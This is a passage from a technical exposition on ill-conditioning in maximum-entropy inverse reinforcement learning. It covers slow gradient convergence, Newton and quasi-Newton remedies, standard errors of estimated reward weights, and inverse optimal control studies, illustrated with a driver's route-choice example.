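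$$e^{-S}\, v^\top C(\theta)\, v \;\le\; v^\top C(\theta')\, v \;\le\; e^{S}\, v^\top C(\theta)\, v, \qquad S = \frac{B\,\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert}{\beta}.$$

In a deterministic environment, B is the largest possible distance between a single trajectory's counts and the expected counts. The curvature in a nearly flat direction can become large, but only if the weights move far enough. Moving the weights by at most β/B changes the curvature in any direction by at most a factor of e.

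For the trip to the station, B is 2.84, so this distance is 0.35 at a temperature of 1. Going from u = 0 to u = −3 moves the weights by 2.12. The bound allows the curvature to fall by a factor of about 400 over that distance, and it actually falls by a factor of 101. When B is unknown, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with twice the largest size of any trajectory's counts, which is 8.5 here. The bound then allows a fall by a factor of more than 60 million, so it is of little use at a distance of 2.12. In random environments, their general constant also grows with the number of steps.

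This matters for anyone who computes C at estimated weights and treats it as the curvature at the true ones. It is why Villin and colleagues begin by cycling through all the environments. The amount of information their guarantee requires from this initial phase grows with the fourth power of trajectory length, so doubling the length multiplies the requirement by about 16. They describe this requirement as a conservative worst case, and in their experiments the method worked well after a much shorter initial phase.

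## Why gradient methods converge slowly

Near-flatness also makes the best weights slow to find. Gradient ascent must use a step size small enough not to overshoot in the direction where the likelihood curves most, and that step size hardly moves the weights in the flat direction. With a condition number κ of 100, gradient ascent can need hundreds of steps to find weights that a method using the curvature finds in one or two.

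### The rate near the best weights

Gradient ascent repeats a single update with step size η:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_k).$$

Near the best weights θ*, the slope is approximately −C(θ_k − θ*). The error e_k = θ_k − θ* therefore follows

$$e_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta C)\, e_k,$$

where I is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ.

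If ηλ is above 2, this factor is below −1, so the error grows and changes sign at every step. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the step size for every direction. A common choice is η = 1/λ_max, which removes the error in the steepest direction in one step and multiplies the error in any other direction by 1 − λ/λ_max. In the flattest direction the factor is 1 − 1/κ.

Both driving examples have a κ of about 100, so each step multiplies the error by about 0.99, and it takes about 458 steps to cut the error to 1 per cent of its initial value. In general, this takes roughly 4.6κ steps. For two features of equal variance, that is about 900 steps at a correlation of 0.99 and about 9,200 at 0.999. The best constant step size, 2/(λ_max + λ_min), only halves the count.

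Suppose the driver has logged 20 trips to the station: 8 were long and 11 used main roads. The best weights are 0.400 per kilometre and −0.603 per minute. Gradient ascent, starting from zero with a step size of 0.5, makes the following progress.

| Steps | Weight per km | Weight per minute | Progress in the flat direction | Gap in expected km | Average log-likelihood still to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
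| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 190 m | 0.0251 |
| 10 | −0.054 | −0.149 | 10% | 9 m | 0.0041 |
| 100 | 0.216 | −0.418 | 63% | 4 m | 0.0007 |
| 458 | 0.395 | −0.598 | 99% | 0.1 m | 0.0000005 |

The sum of the two weights is almost exactly right after two steps, but their difference takes hundreds. The weight per kilometre has the wrong sign for the first 22 steps. A step size of 50 would suit the flat direction, but the first step would take the sum of the weights from 0 to −20, far past its best value of −0.2.

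In the commute example, gradient ascent from zero happens to avoid the problem because the best weights are both −0.035, which puts all of the initial error in the steep direction. In a deterministic environment, exactly flat directions don't slow the ascent either, because the gradient has no component along them. So the relevant κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest nonzero one.

Each gradient step changes the weights, which requires solving the planning problem again, with new backward and forward passes for every destination in the data. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2007) calls this repeated planning a significant barrier to inverse reinforcement learning in general. It suggests running the planner and the weight updates in parallel, since a small change in the weights usually changes the solution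 only a little.

The argument so far treats L as quadratic, which is accurate only near the best weights. Alkır and colleagues prove a convergence rate that doesn't need this approximation, for mean-field games with linear rewards. The curvature of their objective is at most a constant M_L everywhere. If the features and transition probabilities leave no flat directions beyond certain harmless shifts, the curvature is also at least some ρ > 0 within the ball centered on the solution with the starting point on its surface. With a step size of 1/M_L, each step then multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ρ/M_L.

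This bound has the same form as 1 − 1/κ but guarantees slower convergence. Because it applies to the squared error, a 1 per cent weight error is guaranteed only after about 916 steps when the ratio is 100. The constant M_L also grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs, while the largest eigenvalue of the covariance need not grow. With 100 states and four actions, M_L is at least 40 times the largest eigenvalue, so the guaranteed step size is at least 40 times smaller than necessary. The theorem gives no numerical lower limit for ρ, and nearly collinear features can make it arbitrarily small.

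### When to stop

A common stopping test ends gradient ascent when the slope is nearly zero, which means that the expected and demonstrated feature counts nearly match. After ten steps on the trip to the station, the counts match to within 9 metres and about half a second. The slope has fallen by 95 per cent, but the weights have covered only a tenth of the distance to the optimum in the flat direction. The weight error along an eigenvector is the slope in that direction divided by the eigenvalue, so a slope of 0.01 means an error of 0.005 in the steep direction and 0.5 in the flat one.

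Testing for small improvements in the likelihood has the same weakness. When only the error along the flat direction is left, the remaining gain is about κ/2 times the gain from the last step, or 50 times here.

Steepest ascent can pass a convergence test while its fit is still much worse than another method's. In *A Comparison of Algorithms for Maximum Entropy Parameter Estimation*, Malouf (2002) fitted models of the same exponential form as maximum-entropy IRL to language data. He stopped every algorithm when the relative change in the log-likelihood fell below one in ten million. On a data set for extracting sentences from documents, steepest ascent met this test at a divergence of 0.0025 from the training data, while the best method reached 0.00006.

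A better test is to multiply the slope by the inverse of the curvature C, which estimates how far the weights still have to move. After ten steps on the trip to the station, the estimate is about +0.45 for the distance weight and −0.45 for the time weight, almost exactly the changes they still need.

### Noise in sampled gradients

Some methods estimate the expected counts from n trajectories sampled from the learned policy. Along a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the slope is λ times the weight error e, while the sampling noise has a standard deviation of √(λ/n). The two are equal when

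$$n = \frac{1}{\lambda\, e^2}.$$

In the example of the trip to the station, the error e in the flat direction is 0.64 after ten gradient steps. At that point, about 120 sampled trips per step are needed for the slope to be as large as the noise. With ten trips per step, the noise is 3.5 times the slope. Once only a tenth of the original error remains, the number of trips needed rises to about 10,000. The estimated slope would fluctuate around zero, and anyone watching it could easily conclude that gradient ascent had converged.

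The slope still has an effect because the noise partly averages out over many steps, but with a constant step size the weights never stop fluctuating. With ten samples per step and a step size of 0.5, their standard deviation is about 0.16 in the flat direction and 0.22 in the steep one. A smaller step size reduces the fluctuations but slows progress in the flat direction even further.

Shrinking the step size over time can nearly stop progress along the flat direction. Suppose the step size at step k is 0.5/k, a standard type of schedule for noisy gradients. The error in the flat direction then shrinks roughly like k^(−0.01), so after a million steps the weights have covered only 13 per cent of the distance to the optimum along it.

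### Early stopping as a hidden preference

Stopping before convergence favours the starting weights. After k steps, gradient ascent has covered a fraction

$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k$$

of the distance along each eigenvector. After 100 steps from zero, this is essentially 100 per cent in the steep direction but only 63 per cent in the flat one. The other 37 per cent of the estimate in the flat direction still comes from the start.

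If gradient ascent starts with weights of 1 per kilometre and −1 per minute instead of zero, the weights after 100 steps are 0.59 and −0.79 instead of 0.22 and −0.42. Both runs use the same demonstrations and predict almost the same trips. Reporting either pair as the driver's preferences would therefore be misleading, because the weights depend partly on the chosen starting point.

This preference can be useful because it keeps the weights from moving far in directions that the data barely constrain. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect when gradient ascent starts with all weights at zero. But a penalty is visible in the objective, while the effect of early stopping depends on the starting weights, the step size, the number of steps and the units of the features. Papers that use early stopping should therefore report all four.

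### Rescaling and rotating the features

The usual first remedy is to divide each count by its standard deviation. When the trip to the station is measured in kilometres and seconds, this cuts the number of steps from over 400,000 to 458. It doesn't reduce the number of steps in kilometres and minutes, because the two variances are already equal.

Whitening also removes the correlation between the features by replacing them with uncorrelated combinations that each have a variance of 1. For the trip to the station, the new features are (kilometres + minutes) / 2 and (kilometres − minutes) / 0.2. At zero weights, C in these coordinates is the identity matrix, so L curves equally in every direction. One step of gradient ascent with a step size of 1, converted back to the original features, gives weights of 0.4 per kilometre and −0.6 per minute.

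Whitening the features requires a good estimate of C. The covariance of the recorded trips can be a misleading estimate, as in the example of the driver who used only routes A and D. C also changes with the weights, so features that are white at the start may be correlated again by the end. This is a minor problem here because the weights stay in a region where C hardly changes.

### Momentum and Newton's method

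Momentum keeps the features as they are and adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. Successive steps in the flat direction point the same way and build up speed, while those in the steep direction partly cancel. With the best settings, each step eventually shrinks the error by a factor of about

$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}-1}{\sqrt{\kappa}+1},$$

which is 0.82 when κ is 100. About 45 steps then cut the error in both directions to 1 per cent. The best settings depend on the largest and smallest eigenvalues, so they require some knowledge of C.

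Newton's method uses C directly:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + C(\theta_k)^{-1}\, \nabla L(\theta_k).$$

Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix. This divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so a flat direction gets a proportionally larger step. For the trip to the station, the gradient at zero weights is (−0.19, −0.21), and the first Newton step moves the weights to (0.4, −0.6).

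Newton's method can fail far from the best weights. Suppose the driver takes long and short routes equally often, so that u, the sum of the weights, should be zero, but the optimization starts at u = −3. L has almost no curvature in u there, so a full Newton step overshoots to about +98. Practical versions therefore use a line search, which shortens the step until the likelihood improves enough.

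With the 22 features of the taxi study, computing and inverting C takes little computation compared with the planning. If C has exactly flat directions, the method uses the pseudo-inverse instead, which leaves the weights unchanged in those directions. The user then has to choose a threshold below which eigenvalues count as zero. If the threshold is too high, the method treats a nearly flat direction as exactly flat and never moves along it.

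Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) reduced the computation further in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*. They study problems in which the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly and is penalized for departing from a default behaviour. Their OptV algorithm fits the value of each state instead of its cost, then computes the costs with an explicit formula. The log-likelihood is concave in the values and can be computed without planning, so OptV can apply Newton's method with an exact Hessian.

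They also built OptQ, which fits the costs directly and has to solve the planning problem at every step. Its Hessian was too cumbersome to compute, so it uses BFGS, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients. The maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues is a special case of OptQ in which the default behaviour is uniformly random.

In a grid world with obstacles, OptQ gave the same result as OptV but took about 20 times as long. This comparison can't separate the benefit of Newton's method from the benefit of avoiding the planner, and Dvijotham and Todorov attribute the gap mainly to the planner. A drawback of OptV is that any features have to describe values, and features are usually harder to design for values than for costs.

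In *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) evaluated an existing approximation that reduces the computation in each step. It computes the gradient as if a small change in the reward left the optimal policy unchanged. The approximation was considerably faster, and its solutions were nearly as good.

### Natural gradients

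Among small steps of a given length in weight space, ordinary gradient ascent takes the one that increases the likelihood most. The natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari developed in the 1990s, instead compares steps that change the model's predictions by the same small amount. This allows long steps in flat directions, where the predictions hardly change. Measuring the change with the Fisher information gives an update that multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. In a deterministic environment the Fisher information matrix is C, so the natural gradient and Newton's method take identical steps if they use the same step size.

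In a random environment, the log-likelihood of the actions isn't always concave, so its negative Hessian can differ from the Fisher information. Where it isn't concave, a Newton step can reduce the likelihood. A small enough natural-gradient step avoids this because the Fisher information never has negative eigenvalues.

Neu and Szepesvári tested a related method that measures policy change by the squared difference in action probabilities instead of the Fisher information. Their objective was the squared difference between the learned policy and the expert's, rather than a maximum-entropy likelihood. Their grid worlds had 100 squares and five random features, and the data were ten optimal trajectories of 100 steps each. Every algorithm ran for 100 iterations.

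One test used features multiplied by a random invertible matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The new features can express the same rewards, but they tend to be correlated because each one mixes the same five original features with positive coefficients. Another test used features with random noise added instead. The table gives the mean policy errors, including those of RPROP, which adapts the step size for each weight separately.

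| Features | Natural gradient | Plain gradient | RPROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0011 | 0.0130 |
| Linearly transformed | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0110 |
| With added noise | 0.0163 | 0.1377 | 0.0197 |

The transformation made the plain gradient's error 23 times as large, although the method still reached good solutions eventually. It hardly affected the natural gradient, as the theory predicts. The result for noisy features is harder to interpret, because the noise also prevents the features from expressing the true reward exactly.

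On the original features, the plain gradient had the lowest error. It also did best when there were few demonstrations, and the natural gradient did better only with more data. One possible reason is that slow progress in poorly determined directions limits overfitting, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Learning the curvature from past slopes

With very many features, even storing C is impractical. The largest of the four data sets in Malouf's comparison has 264,142 features, so C would have about 70 billion entries. Limited-memory BFGS (L-BFGS) stores only the last few changes in the weights and the slope, typically three to ten, and uses them to approximate the effect of the inverse of C.

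Malouf compared a method of this kind with steepest ascent, conjugate gradients and iterative scaling, then the standard way to fit such models. The conjugate gradient method combines each new slope with the previous search direction to avoid repeating earlier work. The table shows how many times each method evaluated the likelihood and its slope. In inverse reinforcement learning, each evaluation would require solving the planning problem again.

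| Data set | Features | Iterative scaling | Steepest ascent | Conjugate gradients | Limited-memory method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar rules | 246 | 1,187 | 350 | 142 | 81 |
| Grammar with word features | 135,182 | 364 | 1,545 | 281 | 176 |
| Sentence extraction | 198,467 | 1,425 | 3,321 | 537 | 69 |
| Text chunking | 264,142 | 3,495 | 14,527 | 2,813 | 421 |

On text chunking, steepest ascent took almost 24 hours and the limited-memory method took 40 minutes. These figures probably understate the gap, because steepest ascent often stopped further from the maximum. Malouf describes all four data sets as badly ill-conditioned, meaning κ is very large, and notes that many different models give the same likelihood.

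Minka (2003), in *A Comparison of Numerical Optimizers for Logistic Regression*, compared eight algorithms on a closely related model. Conjugate gradients and methods that approximate the curvature were again the fastest, far ahead of iterative scaling. Minka used synthetic data, and Malouf had doubted that such results would carry over to large real problems, so the agreement between the two studies is somewhat reassuring.

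Snoswell and colleagues used a version of L-BFGS for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, fitting 14 weights to 13,551 taxi trips in Porto on a network of 292,604 road segments. Training one model took about eight hours on a 24-core workstation. They didn't try other optimisers, so the study doesn't show how much time L-BFGS saved. The features divide the same distance four ways, by lanes, road type, speed limit and tolls, so the likelihood is exactly flat in three directions, by the same reasoning as for Pittsburgh.

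A fast optimiser also needs a correct gradient. Snoswell and colleagues compared their exact gradients with the approximate ones from two earlier algorithms on a 16-state grid with random transitions. With 50 demonstrations, the average log-likelihood was −133 for the exact gradients and −336 and −365 for the approximate ones. Near-flatness magnifies gradient errors. On the trip to the station, overstating the expected distance by a metre and understating the expected time by 0.06 seconds moves each weight by 0.05. If both errors had the same sign, each weight would move by only 0.0005.

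### A faster route to the same estimate

None of these methods changes the likelihood, so they all lead to the same best weights with the same uncertainty. Newton's method finds in one step that the driver's weights differ by 1.0, while gradient ascent needs 458 steps. The evidence for this difference is weak whichever method is used, because her 20 trips would be only about 10 per cent less probable if the difference were zero.

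Whitening can hide this flatness, because the likelihood is equally sharp in every direction in the new coordinates. The weight on the new difference feature is a tenth of the difference between the original weights, so converting it back multiplies both the estimate and its error by ten.

A closer fit to the training data does not necessarily improve predictions. On the sentence-extraction data, the limited-memory method ended with a divergence from the training data 44 times smaller than that of steepest ascent, but it was right on 95.5 per cent of held-out examples, compared with 96.3 per cent for steepest ascent.

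## How small changes in the demonstrations move the weights

If the driver had made a few of her trips differently, the estimated weights would differ too. A small change in the demonstrated averages moves the weights by roughly that change divided by the curvature. In a direction where the likelihood is nearly flat, changing a handful of trips can therefore double a weight or reverse its sign while the model's predictions hardly change.

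### Dividing by the curvature

At the best weights, the model's expected feature counts equal the demonstrated averages f̃. If the averages change by Δf, the weights have to move by some Δθ until the two match again. A small move Δθ changes the expected counts by CΔθ, so

$$C\,\Delta\theta \approx \Delta f \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \Delta\theta \approx C^{-1}\Delta f.$$

Along an eigenvector of C, the weights move by the change in the averages divided by the eigenvalue.

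Suppose the driver logs 100 trips to the station, half of them long and half short, and 55 of the 100 use main roads. The best weights are +0.50 per kilometre and −0.50 per minute, so their difference w is 1.00. If 60 trips used main roads and the number of long trips stayed the same, her average trip would be 10 metres longer and 0.6 seconds quicker. The best weights would be +1.01 and −1.01, and w would be 2.03. If 45 trips used main roads, the weights would be −0.50 and +0.50.

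The rule predicts the move from 55 to 60 well. Δf is (0.01, −0.01), which lies entirely in the flat direction, where the eigenvalue is 0.0198. Dividing Δf by this eigenvalue gives weight changes of +0.505 and −0.505. The exact changes are +0.512 and −0.512.

The predictions, however, barely change. If trips follow the new weights, predicting them with the old weights lowers the log-probability by an average of 0.005 nats per trip. Over 100 trips that adds up to about 0.5 nats, so the new record is less than twice as probable under the new weights as under the old ones.

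Moving five trips from short to long routes has the same effect on the predictions but a much smaller effect on the weights.

| Change to the 100 trips | Average km | Average minutes | Weight per km | Weight per minute | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five move from back streets to main roads | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.51 | −0.51 | 0.005 nats |
| Five move from short to long routes | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.005 nats |

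The eigenvalues differ by a factor of 100, but the weight changes differ only by a factor of ten, because moving five trips changes the averages ten times less in the flat direction. The routes hardly differ in kilometres minus minutes, which makes the likelihood flat in that direction and also limits how much the average can vary by chance.

Recording errors have no such limit. Suppose the map behind the model is correct, but on every trip the driver's odometer reads 10 metres too long and her clock reads 0.6 seconds too long. Each weight then moves by 0.005. If the clock instead reads 0.6 seconds too short, each weight moves by 0.5, larger by the full factor of 100.

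The rule also shows how much a single trip affects the weights. Leaving out trip i changes the averages by −(f_i − f̃)/(m − 1), where m is the number of trips. If the 100 trips are split evenly among the four routes, deleting one long trip on main roads moves the weights by −0.056 and +0.045. Repeating this calculation for every trip shows, without refitting the model, which demonstrations an estimate depends on most.

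The rule is inaccurate for large changes because C changes as w changes. If 90 of the 100 trips had used main roads, the rule would give w = 8.1, but the exact value is 11.0. If all 100 had used main roads, no finite w would maximize the likelihood, but the rule would still give about 10.

### Standard errors

A shift of five trips can easily happen by chance. If the driver takes main roads with a probability of 0.55, the number of such trips in 100 has a standard deviation of 5.0. So another 100 trips would typically give a w about 1 higher or lower, even if her preferences stayed the same.

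The general formula follows from the perturbation rule. Let G be the covariance of feature counts over the trips that the driver really makes. The average of m independent trips then has covariance G/m, and multiplying the average by C⁻¹ gives the covariance of the estimated weights:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{m}\, C^{-1} G\, C^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recall it as the classical large-sample result for the min-max loss. If the environment is deterministic and the driver chooses as the model predicts, G equals C and the formula simplifies to

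$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{m}\, C^{-1}.$$

The variance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is 1/(mλ), so the standard error is proportional to 1/√λ, which explains the factor of ten in the table. In a random environment, the errors are larger because G also contains the dynamics variance.

For 100 trips to the station at weights near zero,

$$\frac{1}{100}\,C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2525 & -0.2475 \\ -0.2475 & 0.2525 \end{pmatrix}.$$

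The distance and time weights each have a standard error of 0.50. Their errors have a correlation of −0.98, so if the distance weight is too high, the time weight is almost certainly too low by a similar amount. The standard error is only 0.10 for the sum of the weights, u, and 1.0 for their difference, w. The standard errors of the individual weights alone don't show that the sum is known quite precisely.

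If somebody told us the true time weight, the standard error of the distance weight would fall from 0.50 to 0.10. The ratio of the two variances is the variance inflation factor. For two features with correlation ρ it is

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

which is 25.5 here. With more features, the share of a count's variance that the other counts explain takes the place of ρ². In the earlier example with three road types, this share was 94 per cent, so the variance inflation factor for each is about 17.

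Unlike the condition number κ, variance inflation factors don't depend on the units, and there is one for each feature, so they identify the weights that collinearity affects. But a feature that hardly varies can have a variance inflation factor of 1 and still have a very imprecise weight. For example, the weight of the rare ferry has a standard error of about 1 even after a thousand trips.

Collecting four times as many trips of the same kind halves every standard error, but the standard error of the flattest direction remains √κ times that of the steepest, because C, and therefore κ, doesn't depend on m. Reducing the standard error of the distance weight to 0.05 takes about 10,100 trips, or almost 14 years of driving at two trips a day. With uncorrelated features of the same variance, about 400 trips would be enough.

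### When one feature is left out

Collinearity also makes the weights depend on which other features are in the model. Suppose 40 of the 100 trips were long and 55 used main roads. These are the same proportions as in the 20 trips used to compare optimisers, so the best weights are again +0.40 per kilometre and −0.60 per minute. With standard errors of about 0.5, neither weight is significantly different from zero. But their sum is −0.20 with a standard error of 0.10, so if we removed both features, we would lose the finding that the driver avoids long routes.

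Removing only one feature gives the following estimates.

| Features in the model | Weight per km | Weight per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Both | +0.40 ± 0.5 | −0.60 ± 0.5 |
| Kilometres only | −0.19 ± 0.1 | – |
| Minutes only | – | −0.21 ± 0.1 |

The driver appears to like distance in the first row and dislike it in the second. Without minutes in the model, the weight on kilometres covers both distance and time, so it is close to the sum of the two original weights. The smaller standard error is correct only if she doesn't care about time. If she does, the estimate is precise but measures the combined effect of distance and time rather than distance alone.

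### When the driver doesn't follow the model

The simplified formula C⁻¹/m can be too large or too small if the driver doesn't choose as the model predicts. For the commuter who used route A six times and route D three times, C⁻¹/m gives a standard error of 0.5 for the difference between her two weights. The sandwich formula, with the covariance of her own trips as G, gives zero, because kilometres always equal minutes on the routes she uses. Another nine trips on A and D would again put the difference at exactly zero, but this stability isn't evidence that she cares equally about distance and time. The model predicts that she will use B and C on some mornings, but she never does, and the estimate can't reflect that.

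If a driver uses only B and C, equally often, her trips instead vary more in kilometres minus minutes than the model predicts, so the true variance of the estimated difference is twice the value given by C⁻¹/m.

Standard errors from the sandwich formula are often called robust for this reason, although they only describe how much the estimate varies between samples. *ResLogit* (2019), a study of travel choices that adds a neural network to an ordinary logit model, reports both robust standard errors and the simpler kind, which assume a correctly specified model. It notes that some coefficients, such as one for cycling to meetings, are no longer significant with robust standard errors. Its travellers make a single choice instead of a sequence of turns, but the same two formulas apply.

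### Guarantees in the Hessian norm

The formulas above are approximations for large samples. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove bounds that hold for a finite number of demonstrations. They measure the error in the weights with the Hessian norm, which counts each direction in proportion to its curvature. For a weight error δ with components δ_i along the eigenvectors,

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_C^2 = \delta^\top C\,\delta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \delta_i^2.$$

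The two weight changes in the table of moved trips, (0.51, −0.51) and (0.05, 0.05), both have a squared Hessian norm of about 0.01. Their ordinary squared lengths are 0.52 and 0.005.

Let θ_∞ be the weights that would fit best with unlimited demonstrations. At a temperature of 1, the upper bound states that, with enough demonstrations and with a probability of at least 1 − α,

$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta_\infty \rVert_C^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{d_*\log(1/\alpha)}{m} + \frac{B_f^2\,\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\lambda_{\min}\, m^2}.$$

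The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor." B_f is the largest possible size of a trajectory's feature counts, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of C. The effective dimension d_* is the trace of GC⁻¹. It equals the number of features if the environment is deterministic and the model is right, and it can be larger otherwise.

The squared error therefore falls as 1/m once the second term is negligible. The same holds for the divergence between the predicted trajectories and those of the best-fitting model. Earlier bounds for the loss fell only as 1/√m. The new result doesn't require the demonstrator to follow the model or the demonstrations to cover every state.

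The proof starts with a rigorous version of the perturbation rule. As long as the estimate stays in a region around θ_∞ where the curvature changes little,

$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta_\infty \rVert_C \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-e^{-1}}\; \lVert \tilde f - E[\tilde f]\, \rVert_{C^{-1}}.$$

The constant is about 1.58. The norm on the right divides the squared error in the averages along each direction by that direction's eigenvalue. If the likelihood were quadratic, the two sides would be equal with a constant of 1. For the change from 55 to 60 trips on main roads, the ratio is 1.01. The rest of the proof uses a concentration inequality, which limits how far the average of m trips is likely to be from its expected value.

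There is also a lower bound for deterministic environments where the model is right. For any small neighbourhood of weights, once there are enough demonstrations, every estimator has a squared Hessian-norm error of at least a constant times d/m, where d is the number of features, with probability at least one half for some true weights in that neighbourhood. The upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors, so no estimator using the same demonstrations could improve on the rate by more than those factors. Under the classical Cramér–Rao bound, which applies to each direction separately, no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance than C⁻¹/m in any direction.

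Neither result rules out gains from prior knowledge. The number of demonstrations needed for the lower bound to hold can depend on the size of the neighbourhood. If we already know that w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, an estimate from a hundred trips with a standard error of 1.0 can't improve on guessing zero.

#### Small in one norm and large in another

The fast rate is compatible with very inaccurate weights. For 100 trips to the station, the expected squared error in the Hessian norm is d/m, or 0.02, and each of the two directions contributes half of it. To get the ordinary squared error, we have to divide each half by its eigenvalue:

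$$\frac{0.01}{2} + \frac{0.01}{0.02} = 0.005 + 0.5.$$

About 99 per cent of the ordinary squared error is in the flat direction. If the two features were ten times closer to collinear, so that the smaller eigenvalue was 0.002, the expected Hessian-norm error would still be 0.02, but the ordinary squared error would be about 5.

Measuring error in the Hessian norm is reasonable if the goal is to predict behaviour in the same environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, with enough data, the squared norm is equivalent to the divergence between the two trajectory distributions, up to constant factors, so the guarantee concerns predictions even though it is stated in terms of weights.

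The smallest eigenvalue hasn't disappeared from the theorem, however. It is in the second term of the upper bound, which for the station is about 900/m² without the logarithms. The first term is 2/m, so the second is the larger of the two until there are about 450 trips. The smallest eigenvalue also determines how many demonstrations count as enough. Leaving out constants and logarithms again, the condition for this example is

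$$m \;\gtrsim\; \frac{B^2\, d_*}{\lambda_{\min}},$$

where B is the bound of 2.84 on how far a trip's counts can be from their expected values. This comes to about 800 trips. With a smallest eigenvalue of 2 instead of 0.02 it would be eight.

The condition keeps the estimate within a distance of 1/B from θ_∞, where the curvature changes by at most a factor of e. An error below √λ_min/B in the Hessian norm guarantees that the estimate is this close. The typical error in that norm is √(d_*/m), so the condition requires √(d_*/m) to be less than √λ_min/B.

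For the trip to the station, the condition is much stricter than necessary, since the perturbation rule was accurate to within 2 per cent with only 100 trips. The theorem has to cover cases where a unit change in the weights alters a trip's reward by as much as B. In the flat direction, the reward changes by only about 0.14, so the weights can move a long way before the curvature changes much. Another version of the theorem requires no minimum sample size, but its bound is larger by a factor that grows with B and with the largest weights allowed.

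### Simulated movements with known costs

With real demonstrators, we can see that the estimated weights are unstable, but we can't tell which are wrong. In simulations we can, because the researchers choose the true weights. The clearest examples come from inverse optimal control, the branch of control engineering that infers what a moving person or machine is minimising. These studies assume that each movement is optimal and treat deviations as measurement noise or modelling error, instead of using the maximum-entropy likelihood.

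Much of the argument about flatness still applies. Suppose we choose the weights whose optimal trajectory is closest to the recorded one in squared distance. If S is the matrix of derivatives of the predicted trajectory with respect to the weights, and the noise has variance σ², the estimated weights have a covariance of about σ²(SᵀS)⁻¹. SᵀS plays the role of C, and the estimates are imprecise in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the trajectory. But SᵀS isn't a covariance of feature counts, so the numbers in these studies can't be used to predict errors in a maximum-entropy model.

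Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2021), in *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, simulated a walker with a torso, two thighs and two shanks, whose steps minimised a weighted sum of three costs: hip torque, knee torque and the rate at which the torques change. Given one optimal step, their algorithm searched for weights that gave this step a lower total cost than every alternative it could generate. It repeated the search for up to 25 rounds and kept the weights whose predicted step was closest to the original.

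With the correct model and the three correct costs, the average error in the weights was below 1 per cent. Rebula and colleagues then gave the algorithm three extra "distractor" costs that the walker had not been minimising: the angle of the torso, the deviation from a set step length, and the height of the swinging foot. When the three true costs had equal weights, the algorithm assigned substantial weight to foot height and to a second distractor, which the paper identifies as torso angle in one place and step length in another. Earlier rounds had come close to the true weights, but the algorithm chose the wrong ones because they reproduced the step slightly better.

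The distractors caused the largest weight error of all the conditions tested, but the error in the predicted movement was about ten times smaller than with measurement noise, a wrong mass or a wrong speed. Measurement noise caused the largest movement error and the smallest weight error among the imperfect conditions. So how well a model reproduces the movement is a poor indicator of how accurate its weights are.

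In the other three settings, where one true cost had a larger weight than the others, the distractors made little difference. This fits the earlier point that near-flatness can depend on the weights. But each setting had only one demonstrated step, so the study doesn't show how quickly more steps would resolve the confusion.

Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, found a similar pattern in a simulated two-joint arm. The arm reached for a target in 1.2 seconds while minimising a combination of five quantities, including joint velocity, joint torque and joint jerk. They added noise to the joint angles, at 11 levels between 0.1 and 10 degrees for each joint, and estimated the weights from one noisy movement at a time.

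The error in the recovered movement grew steadily with the noise. The weights were mostly accurate, but at some noise levels they were clearly wrong even though the movement matched. Bečanović and colleagues attribute these errors to correlated cost functions, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. When cost functions are correlated, changing the weights hardly changes the movement, but the small change is enough to fit the noise slightly better. They call this overfitting and recommend using more than one demonstration. Each run also started from random weights, so stopping the optimiser too early could have contributed to the errors in the weights.

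Noise can also upset the weights for reasons other than flatness. One popular, faster method looks for the weights that come closest to satisfying the mathematical conditions for optimality, without computing the optimal movement. Bečanović and colleagues report that noise of 0.1 degrees caused large errors in both the weights and the predicted movement when they used this method. If a flat objective were the only problem, the predicted movement would have been nearly right. Checking whether the predicted movement is also wrong therefore helps to tell a flat objective from an unreliable method.

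A single optimal movement may not determine the weights, even without noise. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (Bečanović, Miller and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for weighted sums of quadratic costs, each set of weights has one optimal movement, but many sets can share it. One example has five costs and a movement described by three numbers. The weights must add up to one, which leaves four unknowns, but optimality provides only three equations. A movement that is optimal for some mixture of all five costs is therefore optimal for a range of mixtures. The maximum-entropy model can narrow this range, but only if the demonstrator sometimes deviates from the optimum.

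#### Masses on springs

*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) gives an explicit bound for the effect of poor conditioning. It studies controllers that steer a linear system while minimising a quadratic cost on the state and control inputs. Both the system and the cost are unknown. A matrix M, which can be estimated from the recorded movements, maps any proposed cost weights to a residual that is zero if the movements are optimal for those weights.

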